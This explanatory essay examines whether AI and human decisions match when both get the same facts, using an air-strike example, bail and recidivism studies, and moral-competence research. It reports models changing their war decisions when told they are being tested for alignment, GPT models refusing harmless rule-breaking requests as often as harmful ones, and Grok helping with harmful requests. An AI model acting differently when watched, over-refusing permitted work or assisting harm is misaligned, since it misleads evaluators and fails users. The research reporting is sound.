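# Whether AI and Human Decisions Match When Both Have the Same Information

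## What it means for a person and a machine to decide alike on the same facts

In a same-information comparison, people and a machine receive the same facts and researchers compare their decisions. The facts may come as a court file, a patient's record, a moral dilemma or the situation reports of a simulated international crisis. Many recent comparisons involve language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and answer written prompts with text, often with some randomness. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists fields where people already use them as decision aids, including criminal justice, hiring, law, medicine and national security. Several countries were testing them for military crises by 2024, according to *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava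 and colleagues, 2024). If a machine reaches the decisions a conscientious person would reach, whether it could take over those decisions depends partly on what has matched.

Suppose a commander must decide whether to order an air strike. Staff officers provide a one-page brief. The target is a rocket launcher on the edge of a town, the strike has an 80 per cent chance of destroying it, and the officers expect three civilians to die. They also give a language model the same text and instruct it to answer "strike" or "hold fire". The commander and the model both answer "strike".

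### Verdict, decision rule and reasons

So far only the verdict, the decision in one case, has matched. Suppose the commander approves any strike with at least an even chance of success, provided that no more than five civilians are likely to die, while the model outputs "strike" whenever the chance of success is above 70 per cent, whatever the civilian toll. They agree on this brief. If the expected deaths rose from three to thirty, the commander would hold fire, but the model would still output "strike". A set of test cases with good odds and few bystanders would show perfect agreement, even though the model's output does not depend on civilian deaths.

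A decision rule is the way a decider's verdicts depend on the facts across many cases. An observer can infer it by changing the facts and seeing whether the verdict changes. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) did this for the decision to start a war. The study prompted 20 language models to act as a country's leader and gave them five forecasts, each set to low or high: probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Every model rated its willingness to go to war from 0 to 100 on all 32 combinations, ten times each. Probability of success affected the score most in 17 models, and civilian victims affected it most in the other three. The experiment had no human participants, so it does not show whether a commander's rule would differ. Chupilkin uses "decision rule" to mean only a relationship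 between inputs and outputs, which implies nothing about intentions.

A set of verdicts can also be inconsistent with any ranking of the options. Wasson and colleagues give a military example with three targets of equal value. Hitting target A would make civilians watch soldiers die, hitting B would damage an ally's tanks, and hitting C would destroy a religious site. Suppose a model's answers rank A as worse than B, B as worse than C, and C as worse than A, each with a sensible justification. Any one of these answers might match the commander's, but all three can't come from picking the least bad target, because no ranking is consistent with all of them.

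The paper then tests five real models for such orderings, using pairs of moral violations. A single ranking fitted 36 of 60 sets of choices when the model only had to lean the right way on each pair, and 8 of 60 when the lean had to be at least 90 per cent. Averaging each model's answers over all its sets produced a tidy ranking in four of the five models. It resembled the usual human one, with physical cruelty at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. For three of those four models, the averaged ranking appeared in none of the individual sets, so a researcher who compared only the averages would have wrongly reported a shared moral ranking. The models answered without writing out any reasoning first, which may have made them look less orderly than they would be in use.

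Even when a person and a machine follow the same decision rule, their reasons can differ. Suppose engineers fit a model to ten years of the commander's decisions until it predicts every one of them, and it goes on predicting the commander's decisions on new briefs. When a strike is expected to kill six people, the commander holds fire because six people would die. The model outputs "hold fire" because training adjusted it to reproduce a record in which the commander held fire at that number. Kilov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Discerning What Matters* that a system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would also reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. A model fitted to the commander's decisions would likewise approve the strikes that the commander approved out of exhaustion and later regretted.

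If a person and a machine would give the same answer to every set of facts they could be given, a claim about their reasons needs evidence other than their answers. Philosophers and AI researchers who care about the difference between answers and reasons use the term "moral competence" to mean producing morally appropriate outputs because of the morally relevant considerations.

### How a language model turns a brief into a decision

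Software first splits the brief into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From these, the model scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the system draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes the draw as a weighted random choice controlled by a setting called temperature.

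Softmax divides each score by the temperature, takes the exponential, and scales the results so that they sum to one. In the strike case, suppose "strike" scores 1.0, "hold" scores 0.8 and every other token scores far lower. At a temperature of 1, "strike" has a probability of 55 per cent, so a hundred runs of the same brief would give roughly 55 strikes and 45 holds. At a temperature of 0.1, the split is 88 to 12. At zero, the system always takes the token with the highest score, so in theory the answer never varies.

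In practice, a language model sometimes gives different outputs for the same input. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the problem to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0, but if it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. A provider's servers process many customers' requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The model's scores for possible answers, such as "strike" and "hold", can therefore shift slightly depending on how busy the service is.

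For most briefs, this variation hardly matters. *Beyond Reproducibility*, a 2026 study of token probabilities, found it negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. A 55 per cent probability of "strike" is near the middle of that range. Models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer can vary more, because small rounding differences in the early tokens can lead to different chains of thought, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

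Rewording a dispute usually changes a model's verdict more often than chance alone would. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four models assign blame in 2,939 everyday disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Given identical input three times, the models gave inconsistent verdicts in 4 to 13 per cent of disputes, depending on the model. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather in the story, flipped 7.5 per cent of verdicts, about what chance alone would produce. Retelling the dispute from another point of view flipped 24.3 per cent. On a smaller sample, moving the instructions from the user's message to a separate system message, without changing the dispute, flipped 22.5 per cent. Two reviewers checked a hundred of the rewritten disputes and found the core conflict intact in all of them.

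Those models dated from early 2025 or before. Shrivastava and colleagues had seen something similar in 2024, when rewording a crisis scenario without changing its meaning often changed models' answers more than random sampling did. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025), Oh and Demberg report that models' moral judgements changed when the options were merely relabelled from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

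Newer models still have this problem. Chupilkin's panel included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and half of the runs began the prompt with this sentence: "You are tested for alignment with human values". The forecasts were the same with and without it. Adding the sentence lowered the average willingness to start a war from 20.7 to 7.3 points, with a drop in every model. It also changed the decision rule. Civilian victims became the factor that moved the score most in 12 of the 20 models, up from three, mainly because the chance of success and domestic support had less influence. Chupilkin found no clear general increase in the weight on civilian deaths.

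So the model may have no single answer about the rocket launcher. Its answers vary across runs and across reasonable wordings of the brief, and the one that matched the commander's is a sample from that range. Something similar is true of the commander. Wasson and colleagues point out that people also reverse moral choices when the order or framing of the options changes. Comparing one answer from each side therefore shows little, even if the agreement is measured with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which accounts for agreement by chance.

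### Why the information is rarely identical

The commander remembers earlier strikes when reading the brief. The commander may also know that the officer who wrote it tends to underestimate casualties, or may have noticed the officer hesitate when handing it over. The model receives only the text of the brief, which contains none of this information.

At bail hearings, American judges must decide whether to jail or release a defendant before trial, and the decision depends on a prediction of what the person would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm to make that prediction and compared it with the judges. In one simulation, the algorithm's choices cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent with no change in the number of people jailed, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime.

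The algorithm worked from the case record, while the judges also had the defendant in front of them. When a judge jails someone whose record looks harmless, the record alone can't show whether the judge noticed something real in the courtroom or reacted to something irrelevant. What judges see does seem to affect their decisions a good deal. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, gave an algorithm only the pixels of defendants' mug shots, and it accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in judges' decisions to jail.

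The judges' decisions also limited what anyone could learn afterwards, because the data show whether released defendants committed crimes but not what jailed defendants would have done. If judges jailed people whose manner alarmed them, and were right to be alarmed, then the released defendants were safer than jailed ones with the same record. An algorithm trained on the released defendants would then underestimate the risk of releasing the others. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, traces it to evaluation data that come from the decision system the machine is supposed to improve.

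Kleinberg and colleagues partly got around this problem because courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could start with the people a lenient judge had released, whose outcomes they knew, and let the algorithm choose which of them to jail until the jailing rate matched a stricter judge's. They could then compare the crime that remained with the crime under the stricter judge. The strike case has the same gap in its records, because a commander who holds fire never learns whether three civilians would have died, and it has no obvious equivalent of the lenient judge.

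Better data would not remove a further difficulty in the bail study. Judges may care especially about violent crime or racial inequities, and the algorithm predicted neither. Two deciders can have the same facts, make the same forecast and still decide differently because their goals differ. A mismatch in verdicts does not show whether the forecasts or the goals differed, and a match may hide differences in both that cancel out.

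The machine's extra information comes from training. A famous moral dilemma may well be in the text a model learned from, along with pages of discussion of the right answer, so a match on that dilemma could be closer to recall than to judgement. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used posts from January to March 2025 to reduce overlap with the training text. Outsiders can do little more when companies do not publish that text.

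In one experiment by Kilov and colleagues, which used vignettes from published datasets, models generally outperformed people without expert training. In a second, which used new scenarios that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, several models did significantly worse than people. MINT Research, in *Language Model Moral Competence*, takes this reversal as a sign that standard test cases make moral judgment much easier by pointing out which facts matter. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old, so the size of the gap today is unknown. The strike brief also points out which facts matter, because a staff officer has already gone through the raw reports, decided to include civilian deaths and given a figure for them. Even if a person and the model make the same decision from the brief, the model might have missed the civilians in the raw reports.

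### What a match is supposed to justify

The practical dispute is about substitution, which means letting a machine's output replace a person's decision, with no further human judgement on the case. In the strike case, the model prints "strike" and the missile is fired without the commander deciding anything about this launcher or these three people. Much of the resistance to substitution appeals to moral commitment, meaning that a person holds to a value as their own, cares about what is at stake and answers for what they do.

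There are four main views on whether a machine that makes the same decisions as a person may replace that person. The most permissive is that a machine may do so if its judgements reliably match those of a good human decider, because whether the people affected live or die depends on the decision and not on how it was reached. Sceptics about competence reply that even a great many matching verdicts do not show that the machine responds to the considerations that make a verdict right. A more radical objection is that even a machine with flawless verdicts could not replace human moral commitment, because part of what we owe the people a missile strike will kill is that somebody decided to kill them and will answer for it. The fourth view leaves prediction to machines and judgement about what is worth doing to people. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue on this basis in *Prediction and Judgment*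 that greater military reliance on AI will make the human element in war more important.

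## The case for letting a machine with matching judgements stand in for a person

Suppose a machine's decisions about air strikes match those of conscientious commanders as often as such commanders match one another, and lack of sleep never changes its answer. Keeping the commander in charge then means accepting some strikes that the commander would have refused when rested. Keeping a human judge in court means that two defendants with the same record may be treated differently because one judge was irritable. People who make this case think that anyone who insists on a human decision must explain what the people affected get in return for the extra mistakes.

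### Clinical versus statistical prediction

The argument draws on psychological research that long predates language models. Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* compared two ways of using facts about a person to make a forecast. In clinical prediction, an expert reads the file and forms a judgement. In statistical prediction, a formula combines the facts using weights based on past cases with known outcomes. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two on questions such as whether a prisoner would stay out of jail on parole, and the formula did at least as well in all of them. In 1966 Jack Sawyer extended the comparison to experts who had extra information, such as an interview, and found that they still did no better than the formula. So seeing the staff officer hesitate does not necessarily improve a commander's decision.

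When Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed the field in 1989, there were nearly a hundred such comparisons, with much the same result. In a 1996 preface quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl put the total at 136 studies, of which at most 5 per cent favoured the clinician. The philosophers Bishop and Trout conclude that experts should sometimes hand over their cases to "a simple formula that a smart 8-year-old could solve".

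Most of these formulas are linear models, which multiply each fact by a weight and add up the results. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes argued that such formulas predict better than expert intuition even when every fact has the same weight.

### Why a model of an expert can beat the expert

A formula of Meehl's kind needs a record of how past cases turned out. In *Man versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) wanted to help experts who have no such record, like a psychologist on a suicide prevention line who seldom learns what became of the callers. He proposed fitting a linear model to the expert's own judgements and using it in the expert's place. The model can be more accurate than the expert because it leaves out the random error in the expert's judgements.

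Suppose a clinician uses a set of test scores to rate how likely each of several hundred patients is to be psychotic. Each rating depends partly on how the clinician usually weighs the scores and partly on boredom, tiredness or interruptions, which push some ratings up and others down. This random variation is unrelated to the patients' condition, so it can only make the ratings less accurate. A statistician then builds a model by finding the weights that best reproduce the ratings from the scores. Over hundreds of patients, the random variation mostly cancels out, so the weights end up close to the clinician's usual ones. For any new patient, the model gives roughly the rating the clinician would give on average, without the random variation.

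The gain depends on how noisy the expert is. Suppose the clinician's usual rule correlates at 0.40 with the true diagnosis, where 1 would be perfect, and accounts for 64 per cent of the variation in the ratings. If the rest is noise, the ratings correlate with the truth at only 0.40 × √0.64, or 0.32. Using the rule alone removes the noise and raises the correlation to 0.40.

A linear model also loses something. A good clinician may know that one score matters only when another is high, and a weighted sum can't express that. Goldberg set the gain against the loss in one equation:

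Model's advantage = G × Re × (1 − Rs) − C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

Rs measures how well a linear model reproduces the clinician's ratings, and Re measures how well the best linear model predicts the true diagnosis. G is the correlation between the two models' predictions. C measures whether the clinician's departures from the first model capture anything about the diagnosis that the best linear model misses. If C is zero, those departures add no accuracy, and the model of the clinician predicts the diagnosis better than the clinician does, provided that the model has some validity.

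Goldberg tested this on 29 clinical psychologists, who had each judged 861 psychiatric patients from 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. Hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed the patients as psychotic or neurotic. For the typical clinician, G was 0.68, Re 0.46, Rs 0.77 and C 0.08. The first half of the equation is then about 0.07 and the second a little under 0.05, so the model's advantage is between 0.02 and 0.03. The typical clinician's judgements correlated with the diagnoses at 0.28 and the typical model's at 0.31. The gain is small, but 86 per cent of the models were more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. When Goldberg built each model on a tenth of the cases and tested it on the rest, 72 per cent were still more accurate.

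This helps with the strikes that a commander approved out of exhaustion, which a perfect copy would repeat. A cruder model given only the brief has no information about the commander's tiredness, so it would tend not to repeat those approvals, unless exhaustion coincided with a particular kind of brief. It would still repeat mistakes that the commander makes consistently. Goldberg quotes an earlier warning that if judges share a misconception about how much a fact matters, a model of them will reproduce it.

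In his data, the average of all 29 clinicians' ratings reached 0.35, better than the typical model of one clinician. Modelling that average did not improve it, because averaging had already removed most of the noise. When lives are at stake and there is time, a panel of people may judge better than a model of one person.

The argument from consistency was also about fixed formulas, which always give the same answer to the same input. Language models may give different answers. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, a study from December 2025, gave GPT-4o the same trolley problem 1,000 times, asking whether to pull a lever that would kill one person and save several. GPT-4o answered yes 41.5 per cent of the time and no 30.7 per cent, and mostly avoided a clear answer in the rest. Another model, o1-mini, answered yes 99.2 per cent of the time. An operator could run an inconsistent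 model many times and take the majority verdict, which works like averaging the clinicians, but this would not remove the larger changes in its answers that come from retelling a case from another point of view.

### People and algorithms predicting reoffending

The best-known challenge to the statistical side came from Julia Dressel and Hany Farid's 2018 study of COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. They recruited 400 people online, showed each 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Florida, and asked whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that the pooled answers were right for 67 per cent of 1,000 defendants, compared with 65.2 per cent for COMPAS. Age and number of prior convictions alone were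 enough to match the program's accuracy.

The lay people and COMPAS gave the same prediction for 69.2 per cent of defendants. Two predictors with their accuracy rates and unrelated mistakes would agree on about 55 per cent, so their mistakes were related, but they still disagreed on nearly a third of defendants. Equal accuracy is therefore weak evidence that two predictors reach the same verdicts. They also had different information, since the people saw seven features of each defendant and COMPAS used 137.

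In *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues objected that the experiment had made the task unusually easy for people. The descriptions left out the many irrelevant details in a real case file, and participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, which judges rarely do. Holsinger and colleagues also pointed out that individual participants, who averaged 62 per cent accuracy, had done significantly worse than COMPAS. Participants matched COMPAS only when their answers were pooled.

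Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) tested these objections in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, using 645 participants and four sets of cases. They also trained their own statistical models on the same facts about each defendant that the participants saw, so the comparison was between people and models with the same information. Under conditions like the original ones, the results were close to the original: 64 per cent for people, 65 per cent for COMPAS and 68 per cent for their own model.

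People did worse when the conditions were closer to a court's. Only 11 per cent of the Florida defendants were rearrested for a violent crime, and participants knew this figure. Those who got no feedback on their answers still overestimated the risk and were right 60 per cent of the time, while those with feedback were right 83 per cent of the time. COMPAS and the researchers' model both scored 89 per cent, the same as predicting that nobody would be rearrested for a violent crime.

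Lin and colleagues also looked at how well people and algorithms ranked defendants by risk. For one group of people on probation, both the participants and a statistical model were given ten extra facts about matters such as work and drug use. The half that participants ranked riskiest contained 58 per cent of those who later went back to prison, compared with 80 per cent for the model's riskiest half and about 50 per cent for a random half. The extra facts had improved the model's ranking but done little for the participants'. However, the participants were lay people, whereas a court would be replacing a judge. The model had also learned from the outcomes of other cases, while participants without feedback had not.

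Scientific American reported that researchers from the 2018 study contested the new results. In a talk about her experiment, Dressel stressed that neither people nor COMPAS predicted well, according to the notes in the Berkman Klein Center's *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*. Both overestimated reoffending by black defendants and underestimated it by white ones, although the participants had not been told anyone's race. Holsinger and colleagues reply that when arrest rates differ between groups, a tool whose scores mean the same thing for both groups will necessarily produce different rates of false alarms. Whether or not they are right, a machine that matched these people's predictions would have reproduced the disparity, so the promised gain in fairness can't come from matching alone.

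### Blind comparisons of moral answers

Forecasts of crime are only part of a moral decision. In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a test for the moral part, based on Alan Turing's, which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's. In their moral Turing test, the conversation is about right and wrong. A machine might fail because its answers were recognisably better than a person's, so they added a comparative version. In this version the judge decides only which answers are more moral, and the machine passes if it does at least as well as the human.

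Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, ran both versions of the test with GPT-4 and 286 American adults. University students and GPT-4 had each explained why ten acts, such as robbing a stranger at gunpoint for drug money, were or were not wrong, and the researchers used the best student answers. Before participants knew that a computer had written any of the answers, they rated GPT-4's higher on almost every measure, including virtue and trustworthiness. When they were then told that a computer had written one answer in each pair, they identified it more often than chance. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test but failed the original one, possibly because its answers seemed too good.

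Some studies compare AI models with professional advice-givers, who are a harder test than students. In *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023) found that 404 participants rated ChatGPT's replies to readers' dilemmas as more balanced, complete and empathetic than the columnists' own. Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with ordinary Americans and with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the Ethicist column in the *New York Times*, and found that people rated the model's advice as more trustworthy and more correct.

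GPT-4o might have seen some of those columns in training. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, avoided this by using 20 Ethicist dilemmas published after GPT-4's release. They gave the model one of Appiah's replies as a guide to style and asked lay people, business students and a panel of academics and clergy to compare the advice blind. Participants preferred GPT-4's advice in 57 per cent of choices. The panel preferred it in 55.5 per cent, but the panel was so small that this could easily be chance.

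These results are evidence against the view that machine moral advice is obviously inferior, but they give weaker support for letting a machine stand in for a person. Aharoni and colleagues mostly compared explanations of verdicts that hardly anyone would dispute, such as that armed robbery is wrong. The raters had no answer key, and they could reward an answer for being clear, sympathetic or well written. Aharoni and colleagues worry that people may accept harmful guidance because it sounds better than what a person would write.

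### Machines without fear or revenge

The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the case for substituting machines for soldiers in war in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. As Pfaff (2020) summarises the argument in *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies*, machines should break the laws of war less often than soldiers do, because they often have a better picture of the battlefield and do not act out of self-preservation, fear, anger, revenge or misplaced loyalty.

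When a car drives fast towards a checkpoint, a frightened soldier may shoot before finding out whether the driver is an attacker or a father late for work, because waiting could get the soldier killed. A machine can wait, because its owner would lose only equipment. A soldier whose friend died at the same checkpoint the day before has another reason to shoot, which a machine would not have. Fear and the loss of a friend both push soldiers towards killing people they should spare, so these errors are systematic, and a machine copied from soldiers' behaviour would inherit them. Arkin's machine therefore has to match the verdicts a soldier would reach on a calm day, or the law itself.

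A machine that feels no fear can still make mistakes because of bad data. Pfaff describes a program that some American units in Iraq used to choose safe routes for convoys. It recommended a road where attackers then killed American soldiers. Convoys had stopped using the road because it was so dangerous, so the records showed no recent attacks there and the program scored it as safe. This is the selective labels problem from the bail study, and a driver who remembered why convoys avoided the road would not have made the mistake.

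A calm machine may still miss what matters. Nalin and Tripodi (2023), in *Future Warfare and Responsibility Management in the AI-based Military Decision-making Process*, imagine a family driving past a radar station as a weapon approaches to destroy it. The autonomous weapons they had in mind might continue the attack anyway. They still expect that machines may come to make ethical decisions like those of humans. If a commander chooses the right system for a mission and it makes an unexpected and unethical decision, Nalin and Tripodi would treat the result like a human mistake made in good faith.

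Pfaff would let machines stand in for soldiers where operators cannot intervene, but only if commanders can trust the machines to do at least as well. He also rejects some campaigners' demand that a human controller have full awareness of the target area, since soldiers rarely have that themselves. Arkin's claim is strongest where investigators can establish the facts afterwards, for example whether the person in the car was armed. One could in principle compare a machine's record at checkpoints with soldiers' records.

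### When no outcome shows who was right

Goldberg had the diagnoses, so he could show that his models beat the clinicians, and Lin and colleagues knew who was later arrested. Nothing that happens after the strike will show whether destroying one rocket launcher justified killing three civilians. Investigators can count the dead and check that the launcher was there, but two honest commanders could agree on those facts and still disagree about the strike. Nalin and Tripodi see the same limit in machines built around a fixed standard of right and wrong, which have nothing to apply when no such standard exists.

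A defender can answer that Goldberg designed his method for exactly these cases, since it needs only the expert's judgements, and a commander's decisions contain noise whether or not anyone can mark them. But Goldberg had to assume that what he found where diagnoses existed would also hold where they did not. When the commander holds fire and the model's output is "strike", the commander may be tired. Or the brief may mention that the three civilians are medics treating wounded from both sides, and the commander may have seen that this matters, though the formula has no weight for it. In Goldberg's data, C was only 0.08, so the clinicians' departures from their own rules added little to their accuracy. Nobody can calculate C for the commander without knowing which strikes were right. The nearest substitute is to show commanders their departures weeks later and ask which they stand by. If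 they disown nearly all of them, the case for the model is good.

Others reply that the lack of correct answers to check against is no reason to prefer people, whose decisions can't be checked that way either. Armies already let commanders make these decisions and judge each one by whether a reasonable commander could have made it. A machine whose decisions fall within the range of good commanders' decisions meets the same standard, and a US military research programme on battlefield triage takes a similar approach. This seems right, but it doesn't support the claim that keeping the human leads to more deaths, which requires the machine to be better than people, not just as good. The machine might still be faster and cheaper and might treat similar cases alike. But if every unit uses the same system, that consistency means it will make the same mistakes everywhere, whereas the errors of 29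 clinicians partly cancelled out.

Another reply is that people can settle the values first. Dawes discusses the choice of a bullet for the Denver police, which had to balance considerations such as its power to stop an attacker and the injuries it would cause. People can argue openly about how much each should count, and a formula with agreed or equal weights can then rank the bullets. Similarly, a government could decide in advance how many civilian deaths it would accept to destroy a given kind of target, and a machine could apply that limit in the same way at any hour. The people who set the limit would then have made the moral decision without knowing anything about this launcher or these three civilians.

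## The case that matching verdicts do not show moral competence

In February 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities published a roadmap in *Nature* for testing the moral competence of language models. They distinguish moral competence, which depends on the reasons behind an output, from moral performance, which requires only that outputs be morally appropriate. "You can perform well but not understand," co-author Joshua May, a philosopher, told UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service. The blind comparisons of GPT-4's advice with a columnist's advice measured only performance. May does not think current AI systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be.

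*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the distinction between competence and performance to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated a speaker's knowledge of a language from the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion. Someone who knows a language well can still stumble over a sentence. Haas and colleagues worry about the reverse, where a model performs well without the competence that would explain the same performance in a person.

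### Right answers for the wrong reasons

UAB Reporter describes choosing who should receive an organ transplant as a decision that might call for a competent machine. Suppose a hospital committee gives kidneys to the patients who need them most urgently, and engineers fit a model to its past decisions. Nearly all the urgent patients in the records were on ward 4, so the model learns to favour ward 4. Its choices match the committee's in almost every past case. Then the hospital moves its urgent patients to ward 6, and the model, still favouring ward 4, selects patients with less urgent needs.

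In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar reports a real example with a similar structure. His group asked models to help users get around various rules. Some of the rules were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, and breaking them would harm nobody. In other cases, refusal was clearly justified. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in both kinds of case. A tester who used only cases where refusal was justified would have missed this. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, was just as undiscriminating, but it helped with many harmful requests. Claude and Gemini were better at telling the cases apart.

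A defender of matching can answer that these are gaps in the test cases, which a wider range of cases would expose. This is partly right, since the tests of competence that UAB Reporter describes also look only at outputs and work by widening the range of cases. But nobody can test a system on every case it will meet. Haas and colleagues therefore argue that competence is likely to be "the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". Knowing that a model's verdicts depend on urgency gives some reason to expect good verdicts after the hospital rearranges its wards, and much more reason than knowing only that its earlier verdicts were right.

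### Three obstacles to a test

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), by Haas and colleagues, calls its first obstacle the facsimile problem, meaning that a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without any stable commitments underneath. Because models may already have seen the well-known dilemmas in training, Haas and colleagues want new questions to expose a model that guesses the expected reply. One example involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. They also want testers to ask each question in several wordings and formats, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to the same question when asked for a short free reply instead of a multiple-choice answer.

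The next obstacle is that moral decisions depend on many features of a situation at once. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not usually when the lie protects a surprise party. The day of the week makes no difference. The proposed test changes relevant and irrelevant details of a scenario and checks whether the verdict changes only when it should. In the strike case, a tester might replace the three civilians with members of the launcher's crew in civilian clothes, or move the strike from Monday to Tuesday.

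Pluralism is an obstacle because someone has to decide which changes ought to matter, and people disagree. Moral norms vary across cultures and between areas of life. A model can also produce answers from several incompatible moral outlooks, so it may be unclear which one a test has measured. Haas and colleagues do not think a clever test can solve this, and they suggest a global effort to develop evaluations for particular cultures.

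Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, propose judging models by whether they are reasonable. A reasonable decider's verdicts fall within an acceptable range, rest on adequate reasons and stay consistent across similar cases. Its mistakes are understandable, so other people can anticipate them and take precautions. *Beyond Verdicts* surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the ethics of language models. Of these, 52 compared the models' answers with a reference standard, such as the judgements of online workers. Only ten checked whether a verdict fell within acceptable bounds, which is how armies already judge a commander's decisions.

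### Noticing what matters

Almost every study in the survey gave the model a short written case in which the writer had already picked out the relevant facts. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99 per cent of the work for the model and then testing it on the rest. Vignette writers typically cut the background clutter, use loaded verbs such as "steal" or "save", and end with a question that makes it clear there is a dilemma. Readers also assume that whatever the writer left in is important.

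Kilov and colleagues designed the two experiments in *Discerning What Matters* to examine the missing step. They broke moral reasoning into five parts:

- identifying the morally relevant features of a case
- weighting them by importance
- explaining why each one matters
- combining these reasons into an overall judgement
- recognising what further information would help.

Six models and members of the public answered questions on all five. Nearly 600 online judges in each experiment then compared the answers in pairs, without knowing who or what had written them.

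The researchers used these choices to estimate a score, in log-odds, for each model relative to the public. On 12 published vignettes, GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying relevant features, so judges would prefer its answer to a person's about 58 per cent of the time. GPT-4o beat the public on four of the five parts, and no model did significantly worse than people on any of them.

For the second experiment, the researchers took 12 stories from an unpublished collection, removed the loaded language and surrounded the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet now scored −0.35 for identifying relevant features, which means judges would prefer its answer only about 41 per cent of the time. Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's model also did significantly worse than people at identifying relevant features, and Claude and Gemini did worse at weighting them. Models and people did not differ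 significantly in explaining why features mattered or in reaching a clear judgement.

Professional philosophers also took part in the second experiment, and judges rated their answers no better than the public's on any of the five parts. Philosophical training may not help with everyday dilemmas, or lay judges may not recognise when it does. Lazar, who worked on the study, has since said that length and style often sway such judges.

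The reversal is hard to interpret. The stories in the second experiment were new as well as cluttered, so some of the drop may have come from the models' lack of familiarity with the cases. The researchers also picked the best human answer for each case but used the first answer from each model, which favored the humans in both experiments. There were also only 12 cases, all about personal relationships and similar matters.

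Newer models seem to have largely stopped being distracted by irrelevant material. Lazar describes a follow-up with 1,000 generated cases, in which models listed the relevant features of each case, then listed them again after the researchers added irrelevant details, a surrounding chat or other distractions. The two lists largely agreed. The additions badly confused one very small model, so the test was not trivially easy. Lazar concludes that finding the relevant features of a written case is close to a solved problem, although he allows that the test may not be hard enough. The test mainly compares each model's answers with its own earlier answers, and a case of a few hundred words still leaves out most of what a commander would have to ignore.

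A model that lists the right features may also not base its verdict on them. Zhu and Lazar (2026) cite an experiment by Shaw and colleagues in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* in which incidental emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even when the cases were fairly clear. If this holds for the models in Lazar's follow-up, a model could correctly list the three civilians as the main concern and still change its verdict because the officer who wrote the brief mentioned a recent divorce.

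### Two ways to score the same dilemmas

*MoReBench* (2025), by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, is an attempt to score moral reasoning. They recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy to write marking schemes for 1,000 dilemmas, in which an AI system either advises a person or acts on its own. Each scheme has at least 20 criteria, for a total of 23,018. The experts weighted each criterion from −3, for something that would ruin an answer, to +3, for something essential. A separate language model then checks whether an answer meets each criterion. An answer that meets all the positive criteria and none of the negative ones scores 100, and one that does the opposite scores 0.

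The schemes are supposed to reward good reasoning whichever verdict it leads to. To check this, the researchers asked experts to write high-quality essays arguing for opposite conclusions on 30 of the dilemmas. The two sets of essays averaged 53 and 55, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The researchers then scored the reasoning that 14 models wrote before their final answers. On average, the models satisfied 81 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harmful or illegal advice, but only 48 per cent of those about weighing considerations against one another. (These averages come from the results table; those in the paper's text are lower.) In the strike case, a model with this weakness might mention the launcher and the three civilians, then recommend the strike without explaining why destroying the launcher justified killing the civilians.

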